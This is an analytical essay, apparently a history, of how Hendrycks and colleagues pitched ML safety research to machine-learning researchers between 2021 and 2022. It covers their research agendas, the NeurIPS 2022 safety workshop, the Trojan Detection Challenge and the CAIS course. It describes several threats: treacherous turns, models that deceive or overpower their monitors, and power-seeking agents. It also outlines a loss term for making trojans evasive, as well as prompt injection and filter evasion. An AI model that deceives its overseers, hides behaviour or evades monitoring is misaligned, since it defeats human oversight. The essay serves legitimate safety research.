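| Representative outputs | Knowing when to override a model | Honest models avoid many treacherous turns |
| Hidden functionality | Backdoors, unexpected abilities | Avoiding treacherous turns |
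| Value learning | Clicks measure wellbeing badly | Powerful optimisers will need some superhuman level of skill at learning values |
| Translating values into action | Moral knowledge does not guarantee moral action | Necessary for safe outcomes |
| Proxy gaming | Boat race, bounties on cobras | "Obvious" |
| Value clarification | People's values change | A bad choice could lock in or destroy what is of value |
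| Unintended consequences | Pollution, addictive websites | Models might accidentally work against human values |
| Cybersecurity | Attacks on power grids | The spread of powerful models might be worse than that of nuclear weapons |
| Informed decision-making | Better forecasts for leaders | Fewer rash decisions about advanced AI in a crisis |

In most rows the research task stays the same but the size of the feared loss changes. The change is largest for anomaly detection. Hendrycks wrote that he would have enjoyed discussing at length how anomaly detection could protect against "black balls", Bostrom's term for technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them.

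The entry for unintended consequences is more surprising. The paper had dealt with instrumental goals under this heading, and Hendrycks was now writing for people who had discussed power-seeking for years. Yet he gave the entry one short sentence and did not mention power-seeking anywhere in the note. Caution about academic readers can't explain that omission. It fits better with the low tractability score that Hendrycks and his coauthors had given the problem, since in 2021 they had little to propose to any audience.

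### How Hendrycks and Woodside thought ML worked

Hendrycks and Woodside based their 2022 series on three "pillars": safety researchers should follow the working habits of ML, avoid making AI more capable, and pay attention to organisations and incentives as well as algorithms. Hendrycks and Woodside offered this as a complement to existing alignment research, much of which they considered too mathematical and too remote from deep learning to absorb many new people.

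According to Hendrycks and Woodside, ML researchers make progress once somebody has turned a large aim into a small problem with a metric. They called such problems "microcosms". For example, a designer who wants a faster racing bicycle can start in a wind tunnel, which reproduces air resistance but leaves out most of the race. Researchers had similarly used ImageNet, a benchmark for labelling photographs, to develop methods that later helped with many other tasks. A good metric lets researchers who don't know each other compare methods and notice small gains, so Hendrycks and Woodside wanted one before anything else for a new safety problem.

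Hendrycks and Woodside advocated academic habits but had reservations about peer review. In 2014 the NeurIPS organisers sent a tenth of submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. Random decisions would have given 77.5%. Hendrycks and Woodside still preferred anonymous review to the forums' "trial by upvote", because young researchers seldom hear blunt criticism any other way.

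The attention to organisations comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who has advised several high-risk industries, considers safety culture the most important thing to fix to prevent accidents. Hendrycks and Woodside thought ML's was poor, since many researchers rolled their eyes at the word "alignment". On this view, getting thousands of people to take safety seriously would be worth something even if their papers solved little, because some of them would one day decide how a company tests its most powerful system.

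### Safety research that makes AI stronger

Recruiting thousands of people into safety research could also do harm, because their work can make AI systems more capable in general, a side effect called a capabilities externality. If only a few researchers' work had this effect, it might not matter much, but if a third of the field's did, it could lead to dangerous systems sooner. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore asked researchers to measure a method's effect on general capabilities as well as on safety.

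They illustrated this with anomaly detectors built on image classifiers. The usual score is the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen anomaly more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary picture, so guessing scores 50%. Classifiers that label ordinary photographs more accurately also tend to make better detectors. If C is a classifier's accuracy and f(C) is the detection score that the trend predicts for it, a method's own contribution to safety is roughly

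d = S − f(C)

where S is the score it actually gets. A team that raises S only by raising C has moved along the trend, and d stays at zero. Hendrycks and Woodside estimated that even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% if the trend continued, so ordinary progress would leave much of the problem unsolved.

The principle changed what they recommended. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues had treated honest and truthful outputs together. A year later, Hendrycks and Woodside asked for honesty alone, because they considered truthfulness a mixture of honesty, calibration and accuracy, and a more accurate model is a more capable one. They also advised against training models on people's preferences between, say, two summaries, because people prefer the work of smarter models, and this ruled out much of what other alignment researchers were doing.

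Measuring how safety research affects capabilities captures only the direct effects. Safety research can also advance capabilities indirectly, because reliable systems are easier to sell and the sales fund more powerful ones. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this and judged the effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, but they gave no estimate. They also allowed that trading some capability for safety might one day be worthwhile, but in 2022 they thought it unnecessary because more than a dozen lines of research did not require it.

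### Honesty and power in the fifth post

The fifth post of the series, "Open Problems in AI X-Risk", revisits many of the problems in the 2021 paper, including honest outputs, from the standpoint of existential risk. Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of it.

In the paper, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend honesty as a help to the people who monitor a model. Language models in 2021 produced fluent explanations that they had made up, and produced different ones when someone asked again. Larger models repeated more misconceptions, and some models gave worse answers when they knew better ones. The authors suggested tests to catch a model contradicting itself, on the grounds that a model that asserts only what it believes would be consistent. (This assumes that its beliefs are consistent too.)

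Hendrycks and Woodside start instead from strategic deception, in which a model gains an advantage by saying something it in some sense knows to be false. Such a model could mislead people about its plans and carry them out once nobody could stop it. Honesty research might expose the plans, or produce a model that would reveal them if asked. They hoped for techniques that could detect when what a model says conflicts with what it represents internally.

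A model that lies carefully would pass the test for contradictions but might still fail the comparison with its internal states. So the existential version changes which tool a student ought to build, as well as raising the stakes of the research. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose part of this connection a few pages later, in the paper's passage on proxy gaming, where they recommend honesty research against models that deceive people to win approval. But they do not mention plans that a model might carry out after people have lost control, and those plans are the reason for looking inside the model.

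Hendrycks and Woodside also listed criticisms of each area, including some they did not accept. One criticism of the honesty work is that researchers had so far goaded models into lying in contrived situations. Another is that selecting for models that are both powerful and honest might favour models that tend to gain the upper hand but don't represent this tendency to themselves, so they could answer every question sincerely and still be dangerous. The paper had not included a comparable list for ML researchers.

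Power-seeking, which got one sentence in the final version of the paper, became an area of its own under the name "power-averseness". The aim is to give models an incentive not to acquire more power than they need. For instance, before an agent began a task, another model could predict how much power of each kind the task required, and training could penalise the agent for taking more. An assistant that schedules meetings needs access to calendars but not to the payroll. Hendrycks and Woodside added the argument missing from the paper: power helps agents achieve their goals, people will want to build power-acquiring systems because they are useful, and misaligned ones could permanently disempower humanity.

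They gave research on power-seeking the highest rating for importance and neglectedness and a middle rating for tractability, and said they were working on penalties and limits themselves. They also quoted the awkward question of which army would want a weapon that avoids power. They did not explain how a new measure would avoid the faults that Amodei and colleagues had found in empowerment six years earlier. Still, this is the clearest sign that they had not abandoned the subject. Within eight months of a note that did not address power-seeking, Hendrycks was presenting it to alignment readers as one of the most important problems in the field.

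### The argument for recruiting first

Put together, the newsletter note and the series make an argument with four premises:

1. Making advanced AI safe will take thousands of researchers.
2. Most ML researchers will not join a field that works only on AGI.
3. Problems in present systems resemble later and more dangerous ones closely enough for work on them to help.
4. People who accept safety work now will find stranger risks easier to accept later.

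If all four hold, it makes sense to offer ML researchers present-day problems in their own vocabulary and leave extinction for later.

Hendrycks and Woodside's own figures complicate the argument for drawing thousands of researchers into safety work. The top 1% of papers published at twelve leading conferences in 2016 received 52.7% of the citations, and the bottom half received 2.8%. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that most researchers have essentially no impact on their field. If so, another thousand average papers on safety would change little, and persuading ten outstanding people might do more than persuading a thousand others.

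The premise can be defended in two ways. First, nobody can reliably identify the ten in advance, so a field may need many people to find them. Second, developers have to adopt safety methods as well as invent them, and adoption depends on the attitudes of ordinary engineers. Both arguments favour a much larger field, but neither implies a particular size, and Hendrycks did not explain why he chose a third.

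**No recruits for AGI-only work.** Hendrycks and Woodside had little evidence for this. They said their description of researchers' attitudes relied mainly on Hendrycks's personal experience, because nobody had surveyed experts on AI safety for some time. In his experience, "safety" and "value alignment" were "toxic words". Decades of broken promises and "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed, had given AGI a reputation like nuclear fusion's.

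The premise also combines two explanations. Researchers may have stayed away because talk of AGI embarrassed them, or because it gave them nothing to measure. The 2021 paper needed to change the vocabulary only if embarrassment was the obstacle. If researchers lacked measurable problems, it could have supplied the twelve problems and still discussed extinction openly in the introduction. The paper changed the vocabulary and supplied the problems at the same time, so its reception could not show which change had mattered.

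The resemblance between present and future problems is most convincing for learned goals, where an agent searches for errors in its scoring system much as an attacker does with a classifier. It is weaker for backdoors. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves listed the objection that methods for finding planted faults might miss real hidden behaviour.

Hendrycks and Woodside's series contains a more general reason for doubt. One lesson they draw from systems theory is that a large system does not behave like a smaller version of itself. Their example is deception, which is a poor strategy for a weak AI system but may be a good one for a strong one, so researchers who study weak systems may find no deception to study. Another lesson is that complex systems that work have grown out of simple systems that worked, so people who cannot make today's models safe have little hope of making later ones safe.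 Both lessons can be true, in which case success on present models would be necessary but not sufficient.

They also had a fallback argument in case the work on present models did not carry over. They thought a new technique might one day replace most existing methods, as deep learning had done, but that datasets, habits and some of the trained researchers would survive the change.

Another reason was that gaining acceptance for work on familiar risks now could make it easier to address stranger ones later. Hendrycks argued that if the community would not act against existing risks, it would be harder to persuade it to act against unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but it does not follow that success with familiar risks would lead to work on unfamiliar ones. People might take up the respectable part of safety and feel that they had done their share.

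The history before 2021 gives some grounds for that worry. By Krueger's account, people concerned about existential risk had broadened their vocabulary around 2015 for similar reasons, and the agendas that Critch and Krueger reviewed in 2020 hardly mentioned that risk. Hendrycks and Woodside warned that research could drift if the people doing it did not share its original purpose, and they wanted researchers and funders who did care about existential risk to keep the field relevant. The plan therefore needed a core of people who would keep talking about extinction as the field grew, and they would have more to do as more newcomers joined.

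### Bensinger's case for bluntness

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, also asked in 2022 why concern about AGI had spread so slowly in ML, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Bensinger thought that the arguments were good enough and the introductions plentiful, but that researchers who came to share the concern seldom told their colleagues. AGI sounded weird, colleagues might take the concern as an attack on their field, and scientists had few precedents for steering a technology before it caused a disaster. Each worried researcher therefore saw little sign of worry in others and kept quiet.

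Hendrycks and Woodside also thought that social discomfort made AGI hard to discuss. They treated the discomfort as a fact to work around, whereas Bensinger thought that caution prolonged it. "Overton windows must be shifted with care", they wrote, referring to the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. Bensinger wanted to "throw a brick through the Overton window" by having everyone state their actual views about AGI.

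Bensinger's main example was from 2014, when Stephen Hawking wrote a measured article about the dangers of AI to little effect, and Elon Musk then drew wide attention by saying that AI researchers were "summoning the demon." A reader pointed out that Musk had been reacting to *Superintelligence*, a sober book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which suggests that the blunt remark depended on a respectable book. Bensinger answered that the book was academic in tone but made almost no concessions in content. On that reading, it shows that a careful author can discuss extinction openly and still get a hearing, which counts against the 2021 paper's silence on the subject. But Bostrom was a philosopher writing a book, and did not need to get past conference referees or recruit their students.

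Which strategy works better depends on what ML researchers privately thought. If many were already worried, a few blunt colleagues could free the rest to speak, but if most sincerely found the idea silly, bluntness would confirm their low opinion of the people who held it. The 2016 survey, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, slightly favours Bensinger, though someone who writes "5%" on a form may have given the matter no other thought. Another commenter, who had worked at a large company's AI lab, recalled that mentioning AGI safety over lunch seemed distracting, rude and low-status, and suspected that researchers took their moral concerns from the people around them more than from arguments. That would explain why good introductions had achieved so little. It also supports Hendrycks's attempt to win prestige for safety work, because people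 also learn from those around them what is prestigious.

### Whether the authors should have told everyone

Alignment readers got a fuller account of the agenda than ML researchers did, which some would call a failure of candour. Researchers commit years to a topic, so someone who took up anomaly detection to improve factory alarms had an interest in knowing that they were joining a campaign against human extinction, whether the news would have pleased them or not. ML researchers were also well placed to find faults in the case for existential risk, but they couldn't criticise it in a paper that left it out.

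The paper said nothing false about its purpose, and its authors did not hide their larger motive. Hendrycks published the problem-by-problem map under his own name within weeks, and the introduction to the 2022 series told readers that he had gone into AI to reduce existential risk. Scientists often leave their larger motives out of their papers, and a chemist who studies batteries because of climate change does not have to discuss the climate. The paper also gave reasons for each of the twelve problems that readers could check even if they were not concerned about extinction.

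This defence justifies leaving out motives better than it justifies leaving out arguments. The chemist's readers have everything they need to judge the battery. Readers of the agenda's appendix could not judge its importance ratings, because the ratings depended on "permanent catastrophes" that the agenda neither defined nor argued for. The map was public, but it appeared in a newsletter for alignment researchers, where few of the people Hendrycks hoped to recruit would have looked. The agenda was not fully candid here, but it deceived no one, and a footnote pointing to the map would have fixed most of the problem.

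In a LessWrong discussion of how to introduce ML researchers to AI risk, one participant recommended starting with uncontroversial ideas and giving people time to think through the implications. Another found this alarming, since the method might work just as well for a false conclusion. The first replied that sceptics would be welcome to use the same approach in return. That is a reasonable test, and the agenda passes it as long as the stranger claims eventually reach the same audience, with arguments that people can attack. By mid-2022 Hendrycks had set out these claims for forum readers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which he wrote with Mantas Mazeika, presented them to ML researchers.

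### The problems that did not make the list

People who share the plan's aims could also object to how it selects problems. Hendrycks and Woodside chose areas that suited experiments on existing models and could avoid capabilities externalities, but the most important problem might meet neither criterion. They list inner optimization, which many forum writers considered central, near the end of the fifth post under "possible additional areas", and say that AI would have to become more capable before the work was tractable. Proxy gaming had received the highest importance score in 2021, but they now placed it among the additional areas too, because they could not yet distinguish it from robustness and monitoring applied to agents.

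Hendrycks and Woodside answered with an analogy to investment. They argued that because nobody knew which approach would succeed, the community should diversify even if each researcher specialised. The experience of writing the agenda supported this. Hendrycks reported that some well-informed reviewers had called certain alignment problems unimportant, while others had called the same problems the most critical. Hendrycks and Woodside also rejected the idea that safety research is worthless unless it removes all danger. They answered the objection that humanity gets only one chance by arguing that, although extinction either happens or doesn't, its probability can lie anywhere between zero and one, and lowering it is worthwhile.

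That is a good answer to anyone who demands a complete solution, but a weaker answer to the worry about neglected problems. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the risk came from objectives that arise inside a model during training, and that no area in the portfolio addressed them. Complete success everywhere else would then remove only 40% of the risk, however many people had joined. Spreading work across areas also helps only if the methods can fail independently. Hendrycks and Woodside picked every area partly because researchers could make measurable progress on it with the models of 2022, so many of the resulting methods could fail together if a system behaved differently once it became more capable.

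They did not claim that their list was complete, and they recommended recording ideas that were not yet workable and returning to them as AI improved. They also meant their programme to run alongside the older alignment research, which would continue to study inner optimization. But few people did that research, and the new recruits would be learning a version of safety that treated the older research's central problem as optional for the time being.

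## The NeurIPS workshop and the return of explicit existential risk

Recruiting ML researchers first and telling them about extinction risk later works only if someone does tell them, as Hendrycks soon did. In June 2022, about nine months after the agenda appeared, he and Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois put "X-Risk" in the title of a paper for ML researchers. By that autumn, a NeurIPS workshop that Hendrycks helped organise was offering $50,000 to authors who explained how their work related to existential risk.

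### From "palatable" to "accessible"

Hendrycks had meanwhile started the ML Safety Newsletter. In its third issue, he told alignment readers that he had designed it to cover empirical research and be "palatable to the broader machine learning research community". Most of the issue would have suited any ML digest. One item compared two image-recognition network designs and found that the newer one, the transformer, performed better on unfamiliar pictures but had no inherent advantage against attackers. Another described how mixing fractals into training pictures makes classifiers more reliable.

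The older fears took up little space. Under the heading "Studying Malicious, Secret Turns through Trojans", Hendrycks summarised an experiment in which researchers altered a small fraction of an agent's training observations so that a trigger would later set off a secret and coherent procedure. Forum readers would have recognised the heading as a reference to the treacherous turn, but the summary made sense without that background. The only line on power-seeking was that today's optimal policies tend to seek power and that this will matter more in advanced AI. This was a blunter claim about the future than the 2021 agenda had made, but it described the present carelessly. Turner and colleagues had proved a result about agents that behave optimally in a simplified mathematical model, and real systems don't behave optimally.

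The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, had taken over writing the ML Safety Newsletter by its seventh issue, *MLSN #7*. CAIS still called the newsletter "palatable", but the contents were less cautious. One item covered an attempt at a lie detector for language models and warned that an advanced model might adapt to the method if it had information about it. Another discussed "inner optimizers" by name. Researchers had found that a model learning from examples in its prompt seems to do something like gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training. CAIS presented this as evidence pointing toward inner optimization, but added that it did not show that a whole model is a coherent optimizer.

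In the preface to *MLSN #9*, the ninth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, "palatable" became "accessible". One changed word is slight evidence, but it implies a shift in intended readers from people who might refuse the subject to people who might lack the background.

### Extinction as an engineering problem

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) discussed existential risk explicitly in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They wrote that a wish to reduce this risk motivated much safety research, yet the literature had no grounded way of discussing it. They defined the term in the main text and were careful about likelihood, noting that some estimates for the coming century were in the single-digit percentages. They argued for taking such odds seriously on the same grounds that people give for preparing for pandemics. They were still reluctant to use "AGI", and instead wrote "strong AI" throughout,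 explaining in a terminology note at the end that the two mean the same thing.

Their main tools came from safety engineering. They took the risk formula of the 2021 agenda and added a divisor:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability / ability to cope

A kitchen fire is less of a risk in a town with a fire brigade, because people can put it out and rebuild. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that if people lost control of a strong AI system, their ability to cope might be zero. Their equation divides by the ability to cope, so the risk would then have no limit. This argument was not in the main text of the 2021 agenda. Taken literally, though, the equation would make every such existential risk infinite, so halving the hazard would achieve nothing and nobody could say which of two such risks was worse. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the equation "notional", so it is better read as a list of things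 to work on than as a calculation.

Their measure of reliability is more useful. If a system succeeds with probability p, its "nines of reliability" are

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. For most products there comes a point where another nine is not worth the money. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that existential risk has no such point. Suppose that the chance of a final catastrophe is 1% a year, every year. Civilisation would then last about 100 years on average. One more nine cuts the chance to 0.1% and stretches the average to about 1,000 years, and the next nine multiplies it by ten again.

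This gave people who worked on making small improvements to a score a reason to think that such improvements mattered here too. It also answered researchers who wanted a design that was provably safe in theory. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought these researchers treated safe AI like a mathematics puzzle, when practitioners in every dangerous industry know that some risk always remains. Progress of this kind is hard to measure, because there is no record of existential catastrophes to count in the way an airline counts its failures per million flights. A researcher who claimed to have added a nine would have measured something else, such as a detector's error rate, and assumed that it was connected to existential risk.

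Hendrycks and Mazeika also borrowed a more permissive idea from accident investigation. Investigators used to look for a root cause, but now they look for many contributing factors, including tired operators, expensive safety features and a culture that discourages complaints. They concluded that it would be "simplistic" to demand that every piece of safety research reduce a risk directly. This is sound advice about accidents, but it makes relevance very easy to claim, because almost any paper might improve "safety culture" a little and no critic could show that it hadn't.

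### Eight speculative hazards

Hendrycks and Mazeika listed eight "speculative hazards and failure modes" that could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and matched each with research that might make it less likely.

| Hazard | What might go wrong | Some of the research against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | States or lone attackers use AI for mass destruction | Cyberdefence, anomaly detection |
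| Enfeeblement | People delegate so much that they lose skills and control | Value clarification, power aversion |
| Eroded epistemics | Persuasive AI and tailored disinformation ruin collective judgement | Honest AI, decision tools for leaders |
| Proxy misspecification | A strong system pursues a flawed goal to extremes | Adversarial robustness |
| Value lock-in | One group's values become permanent | Models that allow for moral uncertainty |
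| Emergent functionality | Abilities or goals appear that nobody expected | Transparency, anomaly detection |
| Deception | A system misleads its overseers | Honest AI, trojan detection |
| Power-seeking | Agents gather power and become hard to control | Power aversion |

Hendrycks and Mazeika kept the motive for deception and the Volkswagen precedent from 2021. They added that once a deceptive system had passed its monitors' checks, or could overpower the monitors, it might take a "treacherous turn" and permanently escape human control.

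The paper also gave ML researchers the argument about power-seeking, which the 2021 agenda had left out and Hendrycks and Woodside had set out for forum readers. It connected the two hazards, since an agent that seeks power has an incentive to pretend to be aligned, collude with other AI systems and overpower whatever is monitoring it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave deception and power-seeking a sentence each in the main text and a paragraph or two each in an appendix. Several of the other hazards don't require an AI that schemes, and weaponization, the first on the list, is mostly about people. A reader who found the idea of a treacherous turn absurd could still accept half the list. The appendix entry on value lock-in repeats the entry on proxy misspecification word for word, apparently by mistake.

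Naming existential risk also affected which problems Hendrycks and his co-authors told researchers to work on, although most of the old list survived. The new list again had twelve entries, but it dropped rare events and gave power aversion its own entry, as in the forum series. Adversarial robustness rose to the highest importance rating.

### One X-Risk Sheet, question by question

The paper ends with a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own work. It has seven open-ended questions and eight checkboxes for warning signs, such as a method that depends on human reliability or that companies would have to sacrifice a lot of performance to use. The sheet produces no score, and according to a note at the top, no single answer decides whether a paper is relevant.

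Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, two of which they had co-written. One of the other three, "Neural Cleanse" (2019), presented a method for finding trojans by searching for triggers that would make a network misbehave. The triggers it recovered did not look like the originals, but they were close enough to use in training the bad behaviour away.

The first question is how the work reduces existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that trojans are a "microcosm" for hidden functionality, so tools that find them might one day remove the danger of treacherous turns. They added that today's trojans might be "very different from what real hidden functionality in advanced AI looks like", in which case the work would not matter. They claimed only "at least some chance" that it would carry over, reasoning that deep learning seemed likely to last.

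Direct and indirect effects come next. The direct ones are treacherous turns, hidden functionality and hijacked or weaponised AI, and the indirect ones include better inspection and monitoring. Asked for a future in which the research prevents sudden, large-scale loss of life, Hendrycks and Mazeika argued that since a trojan in a self-driving car could kill a few people, a treacherous turn in a later system might kill many. Their example was an attacker who uses a trojan to bypass the safety locks on a drug-design service in order to design biological weapons.

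This is the weakest answer on the sheet. In the example, a person plants the trojan and a person wants the weapon, while the AI system has no aims. The example is a good reason to detect trojans, but it doesn't show whether detecting them would help against a system with plans of its own, which was the point of the first answer.

The answers about side effects are better. Researchers tick another box if it is implausible that a practical system could ever do the task much better than people. Hendrycks and Mazeika left it empty because unaided people cannot read the inner workings of a network, and added that human-level AI would therefore not automatically have this skill. Researchers must also name a way their work could do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that reliable trojan detection might make armies trust AI more and so speed up its use in weapons. They thought armies had strong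 incentives to do this anyway, and that protection against hijacking outweighed the danger. Readers can dispute that judgement because researchers had to state it on the sheet.

### The workshop and its two prizes

The Workshop on Machine Learning Safety took place at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022. Three of its five organisers, Hendrycks, Steinhardt and Carlini, had co-written the 2021 agenda. The others were Dawn Song, a computer security researcher at Berkeley, and Victoria Krakovna, who had co-organised the safety workshop at ICLR in 2019.

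The organisers described the workshop differently in different places. In the conference programme, NeurIPS's *Workshops*, they called for papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, citing the growing importance of "long-term and long-tail safety risks". This description used the language of 2021 and did not mention existential risk. They told alignment readers that the workshop was, as far as the organisers knew, the first at a top ML conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risk. They also said that interpretability research could reveal an advanced system's goals, and that alignment included keeping agents from pursuing unintended instrumental subgoals.

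The claim to be first depends on the word "explicitly", because the 2019 workshop that Krakovna helped run had already brought long-term safety researchers into an official programme. People had also discussed the subject openly outside the official NeurIPS programme for years. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022*, which announces an informal side event held in partnership with CAIS, quotes participants from the 2018 and 2019 editions and recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as background reading. In 2022, for the first time, authors could win money inside the official programme for discussing existential risk.

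Half of the $100,000 in prizes was for the best papers. According to the fifth issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, which was addressed to ML readers, the other half would go to papers discussing how their work related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". The two-audience arrangement of 2021 had therefore partly broken down, although anyone who read only the conference programme would still have missed the subject of existential risk.

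It was a small share of the money on offer. The same issue advertised four other competitions that did not require contestants to have a view on human extinction. They covered trojans, forecasting, moral uncertainty and tasks that larger language models do worse at, and were worth a little over $1 million in total.

At least two of the best-paper awards went to work of a kind most ML researchers would have found familiar. According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, one went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate for a way to penalise an agent's side effects while still letting it finish its task. Another went to Perez and Ribeiro (2022), whose *Ignore Previous Prompt* showed that simple handwritten text could make GPT-3 abandon its instructions. Side effects were one of the five problems in the 2016 accidents paper, and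 subverting a model with hostile inputs fell under adversarial robustness.

*ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a digest published on the day of the workshop, picked out fifteen papers. About a third were about attackers or ways around a safeguard. One found that an image generator's safety filter blocked just 17 concepts and was easy to evade. Others were closer to the concerns of the alignment forums. Skalse and Abate gave examples of instructions that no reward score can express, such as "always be able to return to the start state", which matters for building cautious agents that avoid irreversible steps. Another paper found that listening to a debate did not help people answer questions better. Alignment writers had been hopeful about debate between AI systems, but people had mostly argued about the idea. ML researchers could test it with experiments, even if the results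 were discouraging, as they were here.

The digest mentioned a system that deceives its creators only once, in discussing a paper on feature visualisation, a technique that generates pictures to show what part of a network responds to. The paper showed that someone can alter a network so that the pictures mislead. The digest's papers were chosen for interest, so they are a poor guide to proportions. Still, they suggest that most of the science at a workshop meant to emphasise existential risk would have looked much the same without that emphasis.

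### Did the prize buy arguments or labels?

Paying ML researchers to write about existential risk is strong evidence against the charge that the Berkeley researchers had dropped the subject, at least for 2022. But it also raises the suspicion that authors added a paragraph on extinction to an unrelated paper for the money.

Some analyses in the new format are thin. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which tests whether models can predict events such as elections and wars, has an X-Risk Sheet in its appendix. The sheet explains how the work reduces existential risk in a single sentence, which states that it "builds towards improving institutional decision making and systemic safety". According to the next answers, the work acts directly against eroded epistemics and manipulative AI, and better decisions would lower the risk of conflict, which would slow the weaponisation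 of AI. These answers mostly repeat terms from the list of hazards. Each step in the reasoning is possible, but the sheet gives no reason to think that leaders would use such forecasts, or that those who did would fight less. An aggressor with better forecasts might choose a better moment to attack.

The sheet for "Jiminy Cricket", one of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own earlier papers, is more substantial. "Jiminy Cricket" used 25 text adventure games, in which researchers had labelled actions as moral or immoral, to test whether agents could play well without doing harm. The sheet includes the obvious objection that the games offer few chances to seek power, so they may have little to do with existential risk. Its reply is that current agents can't even avoid blatant wrongdoing, and that learning basic human values has to come first. This is an argument critics can dispute, and it may be wrong,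 since an agent could learn not to rob a shopkeeper in a game and still deceive its overseers. The sheet also discloses that the team had sped up a widely used text-generation library, which helps capabilities research.

These sheets show what the format allowed, but they are not the workshop's winning entries, so they don't show what the judges rewarded. To discourage mere labelling, the prize rules required authors to engage with existing arguments about existential risk or strategies for reducing it. Authors competed by explaining how their work related to reducing the risk, so a researcher who concluded that the risk was negligible, or that the paper did nothing about it, had little to enter. The same issue of the newsletter also announced a prize from a philanthropic fund that wanted outsiders to scrutinise its assumptions about the future of AI. A similar award at the workshop would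 have brought in the criticism that the 2021 agenda had missed by leaving out the arguments about existential risk.

The analyses also had less effect because of where they appeared. The forecasting paper put its sheet in an appendix. Another NeurIPS paper that the newsletter praised, on predicting viewers' emotions from more than 80,000 videos, also put its discussion of advanced AI in an appendix. The term was no longer taboo, but ML researchers could still skip the part of a paper that used it.

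### The treacherous turn as a competition

The Trojan Detection Challenge, also part of NeurIPS 2022, shows most clearly how the treacherous turn became an ML task. Contestants had to tell whether a network would suddenly change its behaviour "if certain unknown conditions are met". The organisers offered $50,000 and gave their research question as how hard it is to detect hidden functionality "that is trying to stay hidden".

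The translation works because the organisers know which networks contain a trojan, so they can mark every entry and rank the contestants. Hendrycks and Mazeika defended this kind of simplification in general terms, arguing that a problem with every futuristic feature included would be too hard for present methods and would give researchers no feedback on which ideas were bad.

In the contest's question, however, the hidden functionality isn't trying to do anything. The people who planted it are. CAIS's newsletter explains how they can make a trojan evasive. Training ordinarily adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, which measures its mistakes. The designers add a term for how easy the trojan is to spot:

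total loss = ordinary loss + λ × detectability

where λ sets how much weight concealment gets. Detectability includes how far the network's weights and internal activity differ from those of a clean network, and how many different patterns would set the trojan off. Networks trained this way were slightly harder to detect than ordinary trojaned ones, and much harder to reverse-engineer. That is bad news for methods like Neural Cleanse, which rely on recovering something close to the trigger.

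The recipe also shows where the analogy fails, because it needs a clean network to imitate. People building a detector can likewise compare clean and trojaned examples. If ordinary training produced a model with hidden aims, developers might have no clean version to compare it with, because every copy trained the same way could share the fault. They would also have no confirmed examples against which to check a detector's results.

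The trigger is different too. A program can search for a patch planted in a picture or a phrase planted in a text, but a system that chose its own moment could base the choice on many observations, so there might be no single patch or phrase to find. Its behaviour would not have to be fixed in advance either, as it is when an attacker chooses the wrong answer that a trojaned classifier will give.

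Researchers would therefore learn more from a bad result in the contest than from a good one. If the best detectors miss trojans of a known type, even with training examples to learn from, there is little reason to trust them to detect behaviour that nobody planted. Finding nearly all the trojans would still leave open whether the detectors could do this. Unlike the workshop's prize, the contest's did not require entrants to explain how far the comparison between trojans and unplanted behaviour held.

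### After December 2022

The workshop drew academics from well outside the alignment forums. SlidesLive's *Panel Discussion* (2022), a recording from the workshop, lists Sharon Li, Bo Li and Dorsa Sadigh among the speakers, all university researchers in machine learning. The workshop's effect is hard to judge because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days earlier. More than a million people used the chatbot within five days, and many were soon posting ways around its safeguards. Interest in AI safety would probably have grown at ML conferences over the next few years even without the workshop.

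The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) soon went beyond academic recruitment. Its review of 2023, *AISN #28* (2023), lists research, field-building and advocacy as its three areas of work, and says that reducing society-wide risks from AI will take regulation as well as research.

By NeurIPS 2025, other organisations were bringing parts of the 2022 list to the conference. One workshop, *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025), dealt only with the misuse of AI to design pathogens and toxins, a form of weaponization. Britain's AI Security Institute took ten papers to the conference. *UKAISI at NeurIPS 2025* (2025) describes them as ranging from safeguards against misuse to "emerging loss-of-control risks", and announces a full-day workshop with another group and a panel with CAIS on the safety of AI agents. By then a government body could list loss of control among its research topics in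 an ordinary conference notice. The institute presents this work as grounding AI security in "rigorous empirical evidence", which is how Hendrycks had wanted ML researchers to approach the subject.

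## The ML safety courses and the student groups that ran them

The NeurIPS workshop was for people who already did research. For students, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released a free online course in August 2022 called Introduction to ML Safety, which Hendrycks had spent eight months preparing. In *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*, CAIS said that no existing course covered safety research based on experiments with ML systems, and that none followed the university format of lectures, readings and assignments. Its third reason, "perhaps most importantly", was that most existing materials assumed a reader with "higher-than-average openness to AI x-risk", which CAIS did not think anyone should take for granted in ML researchers.

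The reasoning was that of the 2021 agenda, but this time CAIS also promised to explain existential risk.

### Seven parts, with extinction last

The course has 23 lectures in seven parts. Hazard analysis and the four areas of the 2021 agenda come before the part on existential risk.

| Part | Lectures | Programming assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | Deep learning |
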